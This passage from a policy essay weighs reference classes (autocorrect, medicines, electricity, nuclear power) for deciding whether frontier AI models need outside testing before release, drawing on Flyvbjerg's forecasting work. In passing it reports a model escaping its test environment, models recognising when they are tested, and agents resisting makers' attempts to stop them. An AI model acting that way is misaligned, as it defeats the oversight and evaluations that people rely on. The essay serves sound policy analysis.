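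If AI is like electricity, easy copying is mostly good, because defenders get the same tools as attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Google already uses language models to search open-source software for flaws. That helps only with flaws that somebody can patch, and Maas pointed out that AI can exploit some weaknesses that can't be patched. Easy copying could therefore make the same model resemble electricity in one field and a weapon in another.

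## How can a policymaker choose and test a comparison?

The best-tested method for choosing a reference class comes from budgeting for roads and railways, where planners nearly always underestimate costs. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that construction costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. Those forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, turned Kahneman and Tversky's outside view into a procedure that a finance ministry could use.

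### Forecasting a road from other roads

The planner starts by picking a class of finished projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable. She then works out how far each one went over budget and places her own project among them. Flyvbjerg's class for roads had 172 projects, and four fifths of them went over budget by no more than 32%. If the planner accepts a one-in-five chance of an overrun, she adds 32% to her estimate, so a £100 million motorway gets a budget of £132 million. If she accepts an even chance, she adds only 15%. For railways the two figures are 57% and 40%.

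In 2003 the British Treasury told departments to correct for optimism using data from past projects, and in 2004 the Department for Transport adopted Flyvbjerg's percentages for how much to add to a budget. That October the engineering firm Ove Arup used them to check the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated £255 million and added 25% for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. Using the percentages for rail projects, Arup calculated that the budget would need to be £357 million for an even chance of covering the cost and £400 million for an 80% chance.

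Planners may add less to their estimates only if they have evidence that they estimate better than their predecessors did. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that such adjustments can reintroduce the original bias. The same warning applies to anyone who accepts a reference class for AI and then adjusts the resulting estimate heavily on the grounds that AI is different.

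The method seems to work for transport. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun on large British projects fell from 38% before the change to 5% after it. Better building techniques could explain some of that, so Park also looked at 68 American projects from the same period whose planners hadn't used the method. British planners aimed to finish half their projects within budget and managed 62%, while American planners aimed for 70% and managed 53%.

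The two British groups aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one covered public projects of all kinds and the later one covered only transport. Park also left out projects that governments had canceled. The fall in overruns doesn't mean that roads got cheaper, because adding a percentage to the budget shrinks the overrun even if the final cost stays the same. The method also corrected the average much better than it predicted any single project, and one British project still went 176% over budget.

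Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mixed but mostly positive results. The method didn't improve the estimates in a large Danish project, and Iceland's road agency was already forecasting well enough without it. A study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones. Project sponsors can also game it by submitting a low estimate, knowing that someone will raise it later.

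The review also explains that the procedure needs many finished cases because narrowing a class leaves fewer of them. With 172 roads, about 34 lie in the most expensive fifth, but with five roads, a single bad project would determine the figure. No list of 172 finished cases exists for frontier models, and compiling one for catastrophes would require many catastrophes to happen.

### Do good forecasters use more classes?

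Outside construction, the best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence agencies. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) gave randomly chosen participants less than an hour of training, which included how to use comparison classes and base rates. Over four years, the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than the others. But the training also covered averaging, updating and common biases, so nobody knows how much learning to use comparison classes contributed.

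Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to analyze forecasters' written reasons. Asked whether North Korea would launch a longer-range missile that summer, one forecaster speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, and another noted that the last known launch had been in 2017. Forecasters who more often cited past events, as the second did, had better records, and so did those who grappled with opposing arguments. These findings are correlations, and the researchers accept that a shrewd reading of one leader can beat a crude reference class. The questions also resolved within about a year, unlike most questions about AI catastrophe.

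Kahneman advised comparing several reference classes and thinking again if they disagree. In the interview quoted by Conversable Economist, he credited this advice to Flyvbjerg, whom he called the expert. The reference classes for AI disagree sharply, so a policymaker who follows the advice will have to think again, but Kahneman didn't say what she should think about.

### Likenesses and differences

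Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Ernest May set out a method for testing comparisons with the past in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. As War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight* describes it, officials first list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone brings up a past case, they list its similarities to the present and its differences from it. May advised more discussion if they couldn't find at least three of each. Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) adds a column for what each similarity or difference implies, and advises using several past cases. The political scientist Alexander George also stressed the danger of learning from a single case.

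Neustadt and May's model case was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. They examined the comparison and found it persuasive, which helped turn Kennedy against the strike. They dropped weaker comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. However, Neustadt and May invented the method and chose the case themselves, and a careful president might have done well without the method. In the Vietnam debate, George Ball listed the differences from Korea, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

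Another of the book's techniques, "Alexander's question", may help with that. Before deciding, policymakers ask what new evidence would change a presumption. Russell Alexander, a public health expert, asked this in 1976 about a plan to vaccinate the whole American population against swine flu. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the pandemic never came, and the government stopped the program after some recipients developed a rare paralysis. As this case shows, a comparison can make people too cautious as well as not cautious enough.

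In his survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas recommends that people get better at examining AI metaphors instead of looking for the one correct metaphor. He suggests asking which features a metaphor emphasizes, whether those features matter, what it hides, and what follows from hiding it. He also suggests asking which other metaphors were available, and which agencies and remedies each one brings in or shuts out.

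### A short test

These methods suggest three questions to ask about any comparison.

When judging risk, a policymaker can test a comparison by asking whether it shares the cause of the harm in question. One study in Cantarelli and colleagues' review found that reference classes beat other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Autocorrect and chatbots both predict the next word, but autocorrect does harm by making mistakes, while the attack on HAWK was dangerous because the model got the answer right.

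A policymaker can ask whether the person offering a comparison chose it before knowing that its outcome would suit them. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that people who use historical analogies usually already want a particular conclusion. Staff can guard against this by writing down the criteria for the reference class, listing every case that meets them, and only then looking up the outcomes. A comparison that fails this test may still be right, but it deserves more checking.

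A policymaker can test a comparison by checking whether its supporters accept the cases that are awkward for them. A senator who wants AI policy to follow internet policy has to accept Section 230 as part of the comparison, along with the economic growth. If she excludes cases after learning how they turned out, she is relying on an example rather than a reference class.

Nobody has tested whether asking these questions improves anyone's judgment. The tournaments suggest that brief training may help, though Ball's experience gives some reason to doubt it.

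### Should the law require outside testing before release?

Suppose a legislature is deciding whether people outside the company must test a frontier model before its release. The table applies the test for comparisons to four reference classes. It omits the speaker's motives because they depend on who is speaking.

| Class | Rule it implies | What it shares with frontier models | Awkward case for its supporter |
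|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrect | The maker tests it, releases it and fixes mistakes | Software errors that users can see | Recommender feeds, which are also everyday AI |
| Medicines | The government approves each product before sale | Makers can't work out all the effects from the design | Vioxx, a painkiller that passed review and proved dangerous |
| Electricity | Appliances have to meet published standards | The harm depends on what people connect to it | Standards came years after the first power stations |
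| Nuclear power | The operator needs a license, and inspectors stay on site | One failure can harm people who never accepted the risk | Chernobyl, which exploded during a safety test |

A policymaker who compares AI to autocorrect may underestimate the need for outside testing, because users catch autocorrect's mistakes themselves. In 2017, an iPhone update began replacing the letter "i" with a capital A and a symbol. Users noticed at once, and Apple fixed it within days. This worked because the mistake was obvious and the fix reached everyone. The same process would work for a chatbot's clumsy sentences, but not for a model that helps a thief without anyone else noticing, because the thief won't report it.

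Medicines are a much closer match for hidden harm. Vioxx, for example, went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. American companies have had to show evidence of safety before selling a new drug since 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. The companies run most of the trials themselves and the government reviews the results, so the comparison supports outside review more clearly than outside testing. It also has a gap, because some language models can tell when someone is testing them, which a drug can't do. A supporter of this comparison also has to accept that reviews delay useful drugs.

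Nobody approves electricity itself, but laboratories check the appliances people plug in. Fire insurers backed the best-known American laboratory, Underwriters Laboratories, in 1894, twelve years after Edison's power station opened. In the European Union, the makers of most household appliances certify their own products. Both systems rely on engineers knowing how a kettle can start a fire, but nobody yet has equivalent knowledge of how an AI agent could get out of control.

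If AI is regulated like nuclear power, waiting until just before release to test a model would be too late. An American company has traditionally needed one license to build a reactor and another to run it, so the equivalent for AI would start before training. But a licensing system can also cause deaths if it is so expensive that utilities burn coal instead, and anyone who makes this comparison has to count those deaths.

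All four classes rely on somebody watching the product after release who can correct or withdraw it, which a company can't do once people have downloaded its model. Outsiders also check medicines, nuclear plants and many electrical appliances before the public is exposed to them. Autocorrect goes without this check only because users can see its errors and easily undo them. So under any of the four classes, a legislator could defend a narrow rule requiring outsiders to test the most capable models for a short list of harms that users couldn't notice or reverse. The classes still lead to different answers about whether the government must approve the release, who does the testing and when it starts.

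Comparing AI to nuclear power also shows the weakness of a law that covers only released models. A medicine harms nobody while it sits in a warehouse, but a reactor can fail during a test, and an OpenAI model escaped its test environment before any release. Such a law would also miss models that a company uses only internally. As Maas notes, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had a similar gap. It banned putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union developed one that would travel through space without technically entering orbit.

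A legislator doesn't have to decide which reference class is right if she can work out how much risk would justify the cost of a policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing a model costs $10 million including the delay, that a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage, and that testers would catch half of the dangerous ones. Testing is worth it if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 500. If she is 90% sure that the model is as harmless as autocorrect, and thinks it has a 5% chance of being dangerous if it isn't, her overall estimate of the danger is 1 in 200, so she should require the test. If the delay raised the cost to $100 million, the threshold would be 1 in 50 and she shouldn't require it.

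### What if nothing is comparable?

Some people will object that frontier models are too new to belong to any reference class. Flyvbjerg concedes that good classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than anything on record.

He has since become more skeptical of claims to novelty. For *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique. Overruns were about five percentage points larger for each extra point on the scale. When the researchers checked the 59 projects rated 7 or higher against a larger database, they found a similar earlier project for every one. One manager gave a 10 to a warehouse software installation because it was the first in the Czech Republic, although his company had already installed the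 program in nearly 1,000 other places.

That is good evidence about managers, but a frontier model is much newer than a warehouse program, so the article's example of a project with no precedent is more useful. In 2004 a Swedish official had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants, which no other country had done as a national program. The official used Flyvbjerg's figures for transport projects as a minimum, assuming that nuclear work would be at least as risky, and planned to correct the estimate later. Borrowing a class in this way requires knowing whether it understates or overstates the risk. A legislator who used medicines as a minimum for AI would have to argue that models are at least as hard to predict as drugs.

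A policymaker who refuses to compare AI with anything still ends up using a reference class. If a legislature passes no rule because AI is like nothing else, companies will release models as they release ordinary software, which is the rule it would choose if it compared AI to autocorrect. If it bans every model until someone proves it safe, it is treating models much as it treats medicines. In both cases it has used a class without having to defend it. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, summarizing Maas, says that regulators and courts probably have no choice but to compare AI to earlier technologies.

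This reply shows only that people can't avoid comparing, and the available classes may still be poor. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest breaking an unfamiliar project into parts that have precedents. Protecting a frontier model from theft is one such part, because banks and intelligence agencies have long protected files. Security firms have spent decades testing whether someone can break into a network, and they could test whether a model helps. But nobody has a record of what very capable agents do when their makers try to stop them. Any claim about what they would do belongs under "presumed" on Neustadt and May's list, next to the evidence that would change it, such as an agent escaping its test environment again after its makers had fixed the first weakness.
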